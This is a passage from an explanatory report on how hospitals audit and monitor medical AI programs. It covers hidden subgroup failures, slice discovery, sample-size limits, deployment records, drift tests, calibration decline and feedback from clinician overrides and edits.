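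This evidence does not show how often products on the market lose accuracy when they move to new sites. Many research models never had an outside test. A 2019 review cited in the hip fracture audit found that only about a third of studies included one. Reviews that compare AUCs would also have counted the Stanford result as a success. A useful estimate would require results for a defined set of products, each tested at its recommended operating point.

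### The chest drain experiment

A program can also perform as well at a new hospital as it did before and still fail the patients who need it most. The pneumothorax (collapsed lung) model that Liu and colleagues use as an example comes from the 2019 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. In that study, a radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing model trained on ChestX-ray14 and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

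These labels showed that the model's AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, compared with 0.87 overall. When the model flagged an image with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for images without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall result mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated.

The exact share of patients with drains is uncertain. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a different set of labels for the same collection, some of them made by people without medical training. They found drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a collapsed lung, but warn that the labels may not be accurate or representative.

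Olesen and colleagues also connect drains to the gap between the sexes that can remain after balanced training. Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A model that treats a drain as a sign of disease will therefore raise more false alarms among men. The researchers found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes on test cases with the natural distribution of drains, but not when equal shares of men and women had drains. The sexes also differed in other illnesses, which may explain part of the gap.

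A failure may show up in one subgroup but be explained by another. An auditor who had divided the test cases only by sex would have found a real gap and perhaps asked the company for a more balanced training set, which would not have fixed the problem with the drains.

### Searching for subgroups automatically

Olesen and colleagues found the drains with a slice discovery method, a search in which a computer proposes the subgroups. Most such methods work in roughly the same way:

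1. A neural network, either the one under audit or a separate one, produces a representation of each test image.
2. A clustering algorithm puts images with similar representations into the same group.
3. The computer measures the program's errors in each group and ranks the groups.
4. A person looks at the worst groups and tries to work out what the images have in common.

The 2019 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues included an early version of this method, comparing a group of images with many errors to a group with few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the group with many errors and 84% of the group with few, so a radiologist comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains. The same method failed on MURA, the collection of limb X-rays. Metal implants appeared in 29% of the group with many errors and 26% of the other, although the program's performance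 on images with implants clearly differed from its overall performance.

Olesen and colleagues also applied their search to atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, and found a shortcut they had not known about. In the worst group of healthy images, 95 of the 100 they checked showed heart monitor cables, compared with 10 of 100 in the best group. Among the diseased images the pattern was reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. The model had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of disease. The search greatly reduced the labelling needed, because they had to check only 400 images for cables.

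Researchers can test how reliable such searches are by building a failure into a model and checking whether the search finds it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) did this with chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They trained models with three kinds of planted failure, 100 times each, and ran the search on test sets of 300 images. They looked at the ten images that best represented the group and counted how many had the planted feature. For comparison, they calculated the share of all the model's errors that had this feature, which is what an auditor would see by reading errors without a search.

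| Planted failure | Among all errors, without a search | Search using images only | Search using the best combination of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices correlated with a healthy lung | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Very few side views of enlarged hearts in the training data | 30% | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong labels for 30% of diseased frontal views | 67% | 67% | 74% |

The search helped most with the rare side views. The best result there came from the technical data stored with each image, but these data include the view, so the search in effect had the answer already. With wrong labels, searching the images alone was no better than reading the errors. The results improved when the weak group made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%.

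Even these figures overstate how well the method would work for an auditor. Each search produced up to five groups, and the table counts only the one that best matched the planted feature. An auditor would not know the feature in advance and would have to examine all of them.

In patient records, a computer can look for subgroups on whom a model does poorly by searching combinations of recorded characteristics. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. Their method finds the 10% of patients on whom the model does worst, then searches for simple rules that describe them. It produced 13 groups. The model did worst on a group of 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.986 overall. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by more than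 one characteristic, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics produced 748 weak groups, many of which contained largely the same patients. In 50 trials with artificial data, the exhaustive search found a planted weak group 94.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the faster method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

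A low AUC within such a group can also have a harmless explanation. Across the whole hospital, most comparisons are between a patient who deteriorates and one who was never very ill, and these pairs are easy to rank. Such pairs are rare among patients who all have sepsis or respiratory failure, so the AUC would be lower even if the model judged each patient as well as it could.

The most striking result in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* is a group of 738 skin lesions on which the model had 5% accuracy. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the model must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. The search that found this group sorted lesions partly by the model's predictions. When a disease is this rare, most flagged cases are false alarms, so accuracy will be very low in any group made up mainly of flagged cases. The lesions may still share a visual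 feature that explains the false alarms, but the low accuracy does not show that they do.

Naming the group is often the hardest step. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by their balance of fine detail and broad areas of light and dark. They trained models on CheXpert and included images from three other collections in the tests. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and disease rate, in some cases almost twice as much. The models often did clearly worse on images with a very unusual balance, but in some collections they did better on them. A hospital could automatically hold back unusual images for a radiologist, but staff would not know what was wrong with the images or how to prevent it.

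Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, start instead from named categories that clinicians understand, such as age group, camera type and image quality. Where records are missing, they use a program to estimate the category from the image, and they correct its estimates using a small set of cases with complete records. But some patients will end up in the wrong group, which tends to make real differences between groups look smaller.

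### How many cases a subgroup needs

A search can identify possible patient subgroups far faster than a hospital can collect enough cases to confirm them. In the hip fracture audit, the program made three errors on six abnormal hips, an error rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%. The program might be slightly unreliable on such hips or wrong about most of them.

The weakness is nevertheless probably real, although its size is unknown. If ten errors fell at random on 400 hips, a given set of six hips would contain three or more of them less than once in 4,000 times. The radiologist chose this set after seeing the errors and could have noticed many other features. But even with 100 such features to choose from, the chance that at least one would show a pattern this strong is only about 2%.

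Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipate the objection that such small numbers are unreliable. They reply that these methods are meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to prove a statistical effect. Liu and colleagues agree.

This answer is good where the audit found a problem, but weaker where it found none. A hospital loses little by sending hips with Paget's disease to a radiologist until someone has tested more of them. But the 400 cases included only nine subtle fractures, and a program that catches all nine could still have a true miss rate as high as 28% on such fractures.

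Earlier data suggest that the small test in the 2022 audit missed two groups of fractures that the program detects less reliably. The 2019 study tested the same program on 643 fractures, apparently at a lower operating point, since the overall sensitivity was 98.1%. Sensitivity was significantly lower for the 38 subtle fractures (90.0%) and the 81 fractures across the neck of the bone (91.1%). The 2022 audit included only 9 and 23 such fractures, respectively, and neither group looked clearly abnormal.

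Only diseased cases count towards sensitivity, so a large subgroup can still contain too few of them to measure it well. Suppose the wrist program catches 90% of fractures in adults and 80% in children. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 200 fractures in each group, or nearly 700 if the children's figure is 85%. If 1% of the X-rays are of children and 10% of those show a fracture, finding 200 children's fractures would take about 200,000 consecutive X-rays. The hospital would do better to search its archive for children with fractures.

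Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show in *KAISEN* that an audit can miss differences in error rates when patient groups are too small. They created artificial patients for 16 diseases, so they knew how the differences between groups had arisen. The error rates of the age groups differed by 11 percentage points on average, but the audit found no significant difference for any of the diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 diseased patients, too few to detect a difference of less than 33 points. In a separate simulation, even 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a difference of five points.

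Roy and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the smallest difference it could have detected in each group. Petrick and colleagues describe two options for applications to the FDA. Manufacturers can make the study large enough to give precise results for the important subgroups, or report results for whatever cases they have, with confidence intervals. An auditor who reads "no difference between age groups" in the wrist company's test report should ask how many fractures there were in each group.

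### Patients whom the test left out

No method of analysis can find a failure in patients who were not in the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that performs very badly on patients with HIV. If the test data include no patients with HIV, the analysis will not find the problem.

The hip fracture team in Adelaide excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hips (27%) because they contained metal from earlier operations. The team regarded fractures in such hips as a different kind of injury, which is a reasonable way to limit the program's intended use. But people with metal in their hips also fall and come to the emergency department, and the AUC of 0.994 does not measure how well the program detects their fractures.

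During the study, separate AI programs identified hips with metal so that they could be excluded, and people checked all the remaining images. The team says its system can exclude such hips automatically, but a hospital that relied on this without the human check would sometimes send the fracture program an image unlike any in its training or test data. An auditor should therefore also test the exclusion step with images it should reject.

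At Stanford, the team selected 46 hips with fractures and 100 without, then removed images that contained metal or visible personal information. This left 40 hips with fractures and 41 without, so the specificity of 100% was measured on fewer than half of the unbroken hips first selected. The team had no data on race or ethnicity in Adelaide, so it could not compare results between those groups.

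Disease is often far more common in test sets than in clinics, because researchers would otherwise need too many cases. Petrick and colleagues note that sensitivity, specificity and AUC are unaffected if researchers select cases only by whether the disease is present. The share of flags that are correct does change. In the hip fracture test, half of the hips were broken and 191 of the 192 flags were correct.

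Among the hospital's emergency patients, about 14% of the hips were broken. The program's sensitivity there was 94.5% and its specificity was 99.1%. For every 1,000 hips, it would correctly flag about 132 and wrongly flag about 8, so 94% of its flags would be right. In a clinic where only 2% of hips are broken, it would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag about 9, so only 68% would be right.

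This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. In a clinic where fractures are less common, a smaller share of them may be displaced, and the program was less sensitive to subtle fractures. Before the fifth hospital estimates how many of the wrist program's flags will be right, it should find out how common fractures are among its patients and what share of those fractures are hairline cracks.

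## What deployment records show before the correct diagnosis is known

Some patients don't benefit from the wrist program for reasons unrelated to how well it reads X-rays. If the fifth hospital's network loses a third of the images on the way to the program, a patient with an obvious fracture may not be flagged. The training data, validation data and fourth hospital's test could not have revealed this problem. The hospital can find such failures in its own records within days, long before it knows which wrists were broken.

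### What a hospital can record at once

| Record | What an unexpected value may mean |
|---|---|
| Number of X-rays taken and number of scores returned | Some images never reach the program |
| Make of machine, settings and image size | A new machine or new software |
| Missing inputs, such as a side view or a laboratory result | A change in how staff work or in another computer system |
| Rejected images and technical errors | Patients outside the intended use, or a fault |
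| Time from image to score | The flag arrives after the doctor has decided |
| Scores and share of images flagged | Different patients, different images or an unsuitable operating point |
| Staff accepting or dismissing the output | Wrong outputs, or staff who misunderstand the program |

The hospital needs to check these records both case by case and in bulk. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish gradual changes in the data from anomalies, which are single inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model may give a confident wrong answer for an unreadable image. One such image among thousands hardly changes a weekly average, so only an automatic check of each image would catch it.

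A hospital may have to organise all this itself. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Images that never reach the program

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, which used a commercial program called Mia in routine screening in the Aberdeen region of Scotland. Two people read every mammogram (breast X-ray) without seeing Mia's result. If they decided not to recall the woman for further tests but Mia had flagged her mammogram, senior readers reviewed it.

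Between February and October 2023, 17,421 women attended. Of these, 93 opted out of the study and 175 needed new images for technical reasons, which left 17,153. An error in an old computer system ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1% of the 17,153) never went to Mia. Mia's exclusion criteria then ruled out 1,260 of the remaining 12,161 (10.4%). The evaluation covered 10,889 women, or 63% of the 17,153.

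Mia's own logs could not have revealed the timeouts, because they don't record images that never arrived. A loss present from the first day also doesn't show up as a sudden drop in the number of scores. To find such a loss, a hospital has to compare the number of patients imaged with the number of scores returned.

The timeouts seem to have affected women more or less at random. The human readers found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women in one group and 10.3 in the other, and the median age was 60 in both. The same fault could do more harm at the fifth hospital. A timeout after 30 idle minutes would mostly occur on quiet nights, when there may be no radiologist to notice a fracture that the emergency doctor missed.

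Exclusion criteria do not exclude patients at random. For instance, Mia accepts only examinations with exactly four standard images, and a woman with large breasts may need more. De Vries and colleagues note that the benefits they measured do not extend to women whose images Mia can't process. The extra reviews found 11 cancers in women whom the two readers had not recalled, which is 1.0 per 1,000 women evaluated, or 0.64 per 1,000 across all 17,153 women. Fixing the timeout would raise the second rate to about 0.9 if the extra reviews found cancers at the same rate among the women Mia had missed because of it.

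A hospital is more likely to notice a loss that starts suddenly. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 radiology programs that it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count fell to zero for two of them. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the software that sends scans to the right program no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer system had cut the program off from its images, and the clinic retired the program because it already had an alternative model. Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

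A third program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from new CT scanners. These images were larger and had thinner slices, and the program could run for over an hour before stopping without a result. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Each failure looked like a separate problem when staff reported it. The team found what the failures had in common only in its annual review, when it compared the failed scans with the successful ones.

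An auditor can look for features shared by the cases where a program returned nothing, just as with misses and false alarms. This search needs no diagnoses, because a program that returns nothing has plainly failed. Cook and colleagues call this a technical failure. If the program returns a wrong output instead, somebody has to look at it to notice the error.

Counts of what staff do with the output can also mislead. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of responses to a program that measures body composition suddenly rose. The cause was one new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone program and had been clicking on the wrong ones.

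### What the number of flags can show

Suppose the fifth hospital X-rays 400 wrists a week and the program flags 27% of them on average, or 108. If nothing changes, the weekly number will almost always stay between 81 and 135, within three standard deviations of the average. A graph with such limits is called a control chart, and the Mayo Clinic uses them for its run counts. A week with 150 flags needs an explanation, but it may be that more people broke their wrists falling on icy pavements.

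The number of flags is easier to interpret when the disease is rare, as a study of Google's mammography program shows. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested the program on 115,973 past cases from five British screening services, most of them from 2015 and 2016. They counted every cancer found within 39 months. The program had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader.

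They then ran the program silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. They had used older data to choose an operating point for each of the two services. After about two weeks, the program was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers wanted to recall 3.8% and 5.3%. This exceeded the team's limit of two percentage points above the human rate, so they chose a new operating point. The program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services, which left the second service still well over the limit.

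The AUC was 0.98 in both past and new cases, so the program still ranked the images well. Only the operating point had failed. The same happened with the hip fracture program at Stanford, but that program missed fractures instead of raising too many false alarms.

Kelly and colleagues did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the share of women flagged as a substitute for accuracy. It is a good substitute for measuring false alarms. Among the past cases, 1.7% of women had a cancer within 39 months. The program flagged 12.3% of women at the second service in 2023. If the share with cancer was similar that year, the program wrongly flagged at least 10.6% of women, even if it flagged every cancer. Its specificity there was therefore at most about 89%. The share flagged does not limit sensitivity in this way, because the women flagged could have included all of those with cancer or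 none of them.

Among the past cases, the program flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues believe that newer machines contributed to the change in London, along with differences in the mix of patients. They could have anticipated too many flags by comparing machine models in the test data. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate a program at one site and on one device, which rules out such a comparison.

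Mia also flagged more women in GEMINI than in an earlier study at the same site, 14.6% against 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or a software update to the mammography machines as possible causes. With 10,889 women, chance would rarely shift the rate by more than 0.7 points, so the change is probably real unless the earlier study was small. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this. The screening centre then postponed further changes to its machines until after the study, so the results come from unusually stable conditions.

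A hospital can't judge its number of flags by another hospital's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares six studies of recall rates with and without AI. With AI, the change in recall rate ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. The review attributes the differences to the choice of threshold and how readers settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

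### Whether silent running produces test data or deployment data

When Google's program scored the London mammograms, they were much like deployment data, because they were live cases that came through the hospitals' real computer systems and nobody knew the answers. But nobody was using the program's output. Three months later, Kelly and colleagues knew which 73 women had been diagnosed with cancer, and the cases could serve as test data. By then, they had also used the first cases to choose the new operating point, so only the 5,588 cases from after the change can provide a fair test of it, not the 3,678 from before. How an audit can use a case depends on whether its answer is known and whether anyone has used it to adjust the program, and both can change during a silent run.

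Silent running has an advantage over ordinary use as a source of test data, because the program cannot influence the diagnoses later used to judge it. But nobody follows up its flags, so a cancer that only the program flags counts as a false alarm until it is found some other way. GEMINI avoided part of this problem by having senior readers review the cases of the 1,345 women whom only Mia flagged for recall. They recalled 55, and 11 had cancer. In a purely silent run, those 11 would at first have counted as false alarms.

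In an early silent run, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, operated Mia in the background for eight months at a screening service in Birmingham. The human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses, and Mia had not flagged 20 of these women. Because the human readers made all the decisions, Mia's misses harmed no one, and the auditors had 20 misses to examine. The missed cancers varied in size, type and appearance, so no single failure mode stood out.

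Two months of silent running in a screening programme is too short to compare an AI system with human readers within subgroups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that this comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found by screening in each subgroup, at least twice as many as they had in total.

### Missing inputs and declining calibration

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts which hospital patients will soon need intensive care, system B predicts sepsis, system C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D predicts poor outcomes from CT and MRI scans. Nobody changed the models or their operating points during this time.

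Kopanitsa measured calibration mainly by the calibration slope. The slope is a statistical estimate of how much the actual risk rises with the predicted risk, with both expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an event to the probability of no event). It should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so patients with high scores are at less risk than predicted and patients with low scores may be at more.

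| System | AUC before deployment | AUC in months 0–5 | AUC later | Slope before deployment | Slope in months 0–5 | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Working out what this means for patients also requires the intercept, which shifts all the risks up or down. For system A, it fell from 0.02 to −0.18 and then to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same statistical model, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an actual risk of about 74% in the first six months and 65% later, while a predicted risk of 5% eventually corresponded to about 8%.

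Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before the AUC does. A fall of 0.01 in the AUC and a fall of 0.13 in the slope are hard to compare because they are on different scales. But for systems A and B, the early change in slope was clearly larger than chance would explain, while the change in AUC was not. System D doesn't fit the pattern, because its AUC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still compatible with 1. Guan and colleagues cite a separate study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which calibration deteriorated over nine years while the models' ability to rank patients remained stable.

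The AUC and the slope can be calculated only when outcomes are known, so Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs in the records available at the time of each prediction. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing. For systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Delays in the data were associated with worse calibration in three of the systems. On a common scale, the association with missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42. The associations with changes in patient demographics were weaker, from −0.03 to −0.06, and none differed clearly from zero.

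These are associations, and Kopanitsa does not claim that missing inputs caused the decline. Each system contributes at most about 24 months of data, and two quantities that both drift in one direction will correlate even if they are unrelated. The demographics may have changed too little to have a measurable effect. All four systems also belong to one organisation, where a single change to the record system could have affected several of them at once.

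The warning signs were also weakest where a hospital would need them most. The association with missing inputs was strongest for system A, but its outcomes are known within one to three days, so the hospital could have checked the predictions directly. For system C, whose outcomes take two to eight weeks, the association was about half as strong. Missing inputs are worth tracking whatever their effect on calibration, because a hospital can often repair the cause.

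### How a drift test compares two samples

A drift test checks whether recent data differ from earlier data by more than chance would explain. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to monitor AI systems with a series of such tests, with a known rate of false alarms, instead of occasional manual checks. A test of the wrist program's scores could work as follows.

1. The hospital takes a reference sample, say 400 scores from its first month, and a current sample of 400 scores from the past week.
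2. It assumes for the moment that both samples come from the same distribution.
3. For every possible score, it compares the share of each sample at or below that score. Suppose the largest gap is at 0.5, where the shares are 73% and 62%. The gap is 0.11.
4. It compares the gap with a critical value. If the assumption in step 2 were true, two samples of 400 would produce a gap above about 0.096 only 5% of the time.
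5. Since 0.11 is larger, the hospital concludes that the scores have changed.

This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of several that the Mayo Clinic uses. It also works for inputs that are single numbers, such as age or image brightness. Whole images require other tests, which usually compare a neural network's representations of the images. Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on data with so many dimensions need large samples to detect a change.

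The result depends heavily on sample size. With 100 scores in each sample, the critical value would be about 0.19 and the same gap would not be significant. With 40,000 in each, a gap of one percentage point would be significant, though it might make no difference to any patient. A weekly test at the 5% level also produces two or three false alarms a year, and ten such tests each week produce about 26.

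If the hospital uses its own first month as the reference, it can't discover a problem that was there from the start. The Mayo Clinic compares scanner settings and patient characteristics with the data used in development, which it has because it built the programs. The fifth hospital could make a similar comparison without the images if the company supplied the distribution of scores and image settings in its validation data.

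Even a large shift may be harmless. If the hospital opens a sports clinic, its patients will be younger and the scores may change, but the program may still read their wrist images accurately.

### Estimating performance without labels

If a program is well calibrated, its accuracy can be estimated from its scores alone. Suppose it gives four wrists scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and flags those above 0.5. The chances that its decisions are right are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so the expected number of correct decisions is 3.3 out of four. The scores also add up to 2.1 expected fractures, of which 1.7 are among the flagged wrists, so the estimated sensitivity is 81%.

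This estimate fails when calibration has deteriorated, as it did in Kopanitsa's four systems. A hospital that trusted system A's scores would have expected 80 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 80% to need intensive care, when the true number had fallen to about 65. The estimate would have been too optimistic, so it would not have alerted the hospital to the deterioration.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M, which is meant to detect only changes that make a model less accurate. It uses the fact that equally good versions of a model can differ more on unfamiliar cases, as the ten versions of the eye disease program did.

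1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible values for each output instead of a single value. The computer can then draw many slightly different versions of the model at little cost.
2. Before deployment, the developer takes a batch of cases that were not used in training, for example 50. The computer draws many versions and counts how often each one disagrees with the main model. It records the highest rate of disagreement.
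3. The developer repeats this with many batches, which shows how high the figure normally gets. Suppose it is 12% or less in 95% of batches.
4. In use, the computer does the same with each new batch of 50 live cases. If one version disagrees with the main model on 10 of them, the figure is 20% and the monitor raises an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data where they knew the model had become less accurate, while keeping false alarms on unchanged data below 10%. On microscope images of lymph nodes from a new hospital, it raised the alarm in 89% of trials with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. On heart disease records from other hospitals, the figures were 38% and 69%, and they varied widely between runs. An ordinary drift test detected the change in the heart records 98% of the time with batches of 50.

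D3M should raise fewer unnecessary alarms than ordinary drift tests. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 14 days on hospital records from before 2018 and ran it on later patients. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

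D3M needs no training data once it is set up, so a hospital could run it without access to the company's images. But the company would have to build it into the program and calibrate it on cases it held back. The monitor also gives only a yes or no, so the hospital would not learn how many fractures the program was missing. D3M can fail altogether if every version of the program makes the same mistake. If all versions of the wrist program rely on the metal beads, they may all give low scores to faint fractures without a bead, and the monitor will detect no disagreement.

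### Two hospitals with identical records

Refining these methods cannot make diagnoses unnecessary. Two hospitals could each send the program 1,000 wrist X-rays, with identical images in both sets. The program would give identical scores and flag the same 270 images at both hospitals. In this example, 90 of the flagged wrists are broken at each hospital.

The hospitals differ only in the 730 patients without a flag. Of these, 10 have a fracture at the first hospital and 60 at the second. The program misses more fractures at the second hospital because patients there arrive sooner after their falls, and a crack in the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, often doesn't show on an early X-ray. The program's sensitivity is 90% at the first hospital (90 of 100 fractures) and 60% at the second (90 of 150).

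A drift test, D3M and an estimate from the scores all use only the images and scores, which are the same at both hospitals. Each method must therefore give the same result for both, so an estimate of sensitivity must be wrong for at least one. Dolin and colleagues call it concept drift when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes while the inputs stay the same, and their test for it requires labels. Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for D3M, but only under assumptions about how the data and the correct answers may change, and a hospital cannot check those assumptions without labels.

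Fairly few diagnoses would be enough to tell the two hospitals apart. If each gave an MRI scan to 100 randomly chosen unflagged patients, the first would find one or two fractures on average and the second about eight.

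## What deployment records show once outcomes are known

A hospital can learn about some of the program's misses without arranging extra scans. Some patients come back because the wrist still hurts, and a second X-ray shows the break. Doctors also dismiss flags, patients complain and staff file incident reports. However, routine care provides this evidence for only some patients, and the program's output influences which ones.

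| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later diagnosis | Missed disease that brought the patient back | Patients who went elsewhere or recovered without a diagnosis |
| Pathology or surgery | A firm answer for patients who had a biopsy or an operation | Nearly everyone whom doctors thought healthy |
| Override of an alert | Cases in which the clinician disagreed with the program | Errors that the clinician shared or didn't notice |
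| Edit to AI-drafted text | Passages that the clinician changed | Errors that the clinician left in |
| User rating | Outputs that pleased or annoyed someone enough to respond | Nearly all other outputs |
| Complaint | Harm or delay that the patient noticed | Harm that the patient did not connect with the visit |
| Incident report | Events that staff recognised and had time to report | Errors without visible harm, or errors that staff blamed on a colleague |

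Later diagnoses and pathology results can serve as ground truth for the patients they cover, but they take days to arrive for some of the systems that Kopanitsa followed and years for breast cancer. Other sources, such as the adverse event registers and user feedback that Liu and colleagues suggest, provide only weak labels.

### Overrides and ratings

When a doctor dismisses an alert, either the doctor or the program may be wrong. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a commercial program used at 12 German screening sites. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the program finds it highly suspicious, an alert prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Among 260,739 women screened with the program's help, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to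 204 cancer diagnoses.

They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how often those rejections were correct. An auditor who counted every rejected alert as a false alarm would be judging the program by the opinions it was meant to correct. Acceptance is not a reliable label either, since 873 accepted alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

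Overrides also don't reveal errors that the clinician and the program share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the language model in 60, and both in 15. Even if clinicians always held to their own correct judgement, they would override only 60 of the model's 75 errors. The other 15, a fifth of the total, could easily look like agreement. If the clinician and the model erred independently, they would share only about seven errors, but a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

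*Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Without that record, an auditor can't tell whether a clinician already agreed with the model or was persuaded by it.

Another problem with ratings is that few people give them. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that staff at an academic medical centre can consult from within the patient's record. Users can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%) between September 2025 and April 2026. Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more.

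A user may also reject a correct answer because it is too long or does not suit the task. Unell and colleagues tried to predict rejections before the model answered. They reached an AUC of about 0.62 using only the question, and 0.72 after adding the user's profession and department and which of two language models would answer. Rejection therefore depends partly on who is asking. Users rejected about 39% of the answers they rated in the last 19 weeks, but that share may not apply to the unrated answers.

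### Edits to drafted notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Clinicians change much text that was not wrong, so the differences between the draft and the signed note are not simply a list of errors.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 AI-drafted notes and found a problem in about a third. Omissions were the most common (18%), followed by hallucinations (11.5%), meaning inaccurate statements about things nobody had discussed. In 5.3% of the rated drafts, an error could have done serious harm if left uncorrected.

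For 960 notes, the vendor also supplied the share of words changed. Physicians had edited 85% of these notes, whereas they reported a problem in a third of the notes in the other sample. Although the samples differ, many edits evidently did not correct errors. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, so heavy editing may only reflect a physician's habits.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined such edits in notes from 30,000 consultations in the United States. They have ties to Abridge, a company that makes AI scribes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor may add a laboratory result that the model never received, which improves the note but does not reveal an error by the model.

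They sort edits by whether the edit changes clinical content or only style, whether the model's input supports the edit, and whether the edit reflects one clinician's preference. An auditor should look mainly for changes to clinical content that the input supports. For example, if the patient said "right wrist", the draft says "left wrist" and the doctor corrects it, the model made an error.

Jeong and colleagues also trained models on simulated edits to hospital summaries. Models trained on all the edits wrote more unsupported statements, but filtering out unsupported and personal edits largely prevented this. A company that treats every edit as a correction may therefore make its program worse.

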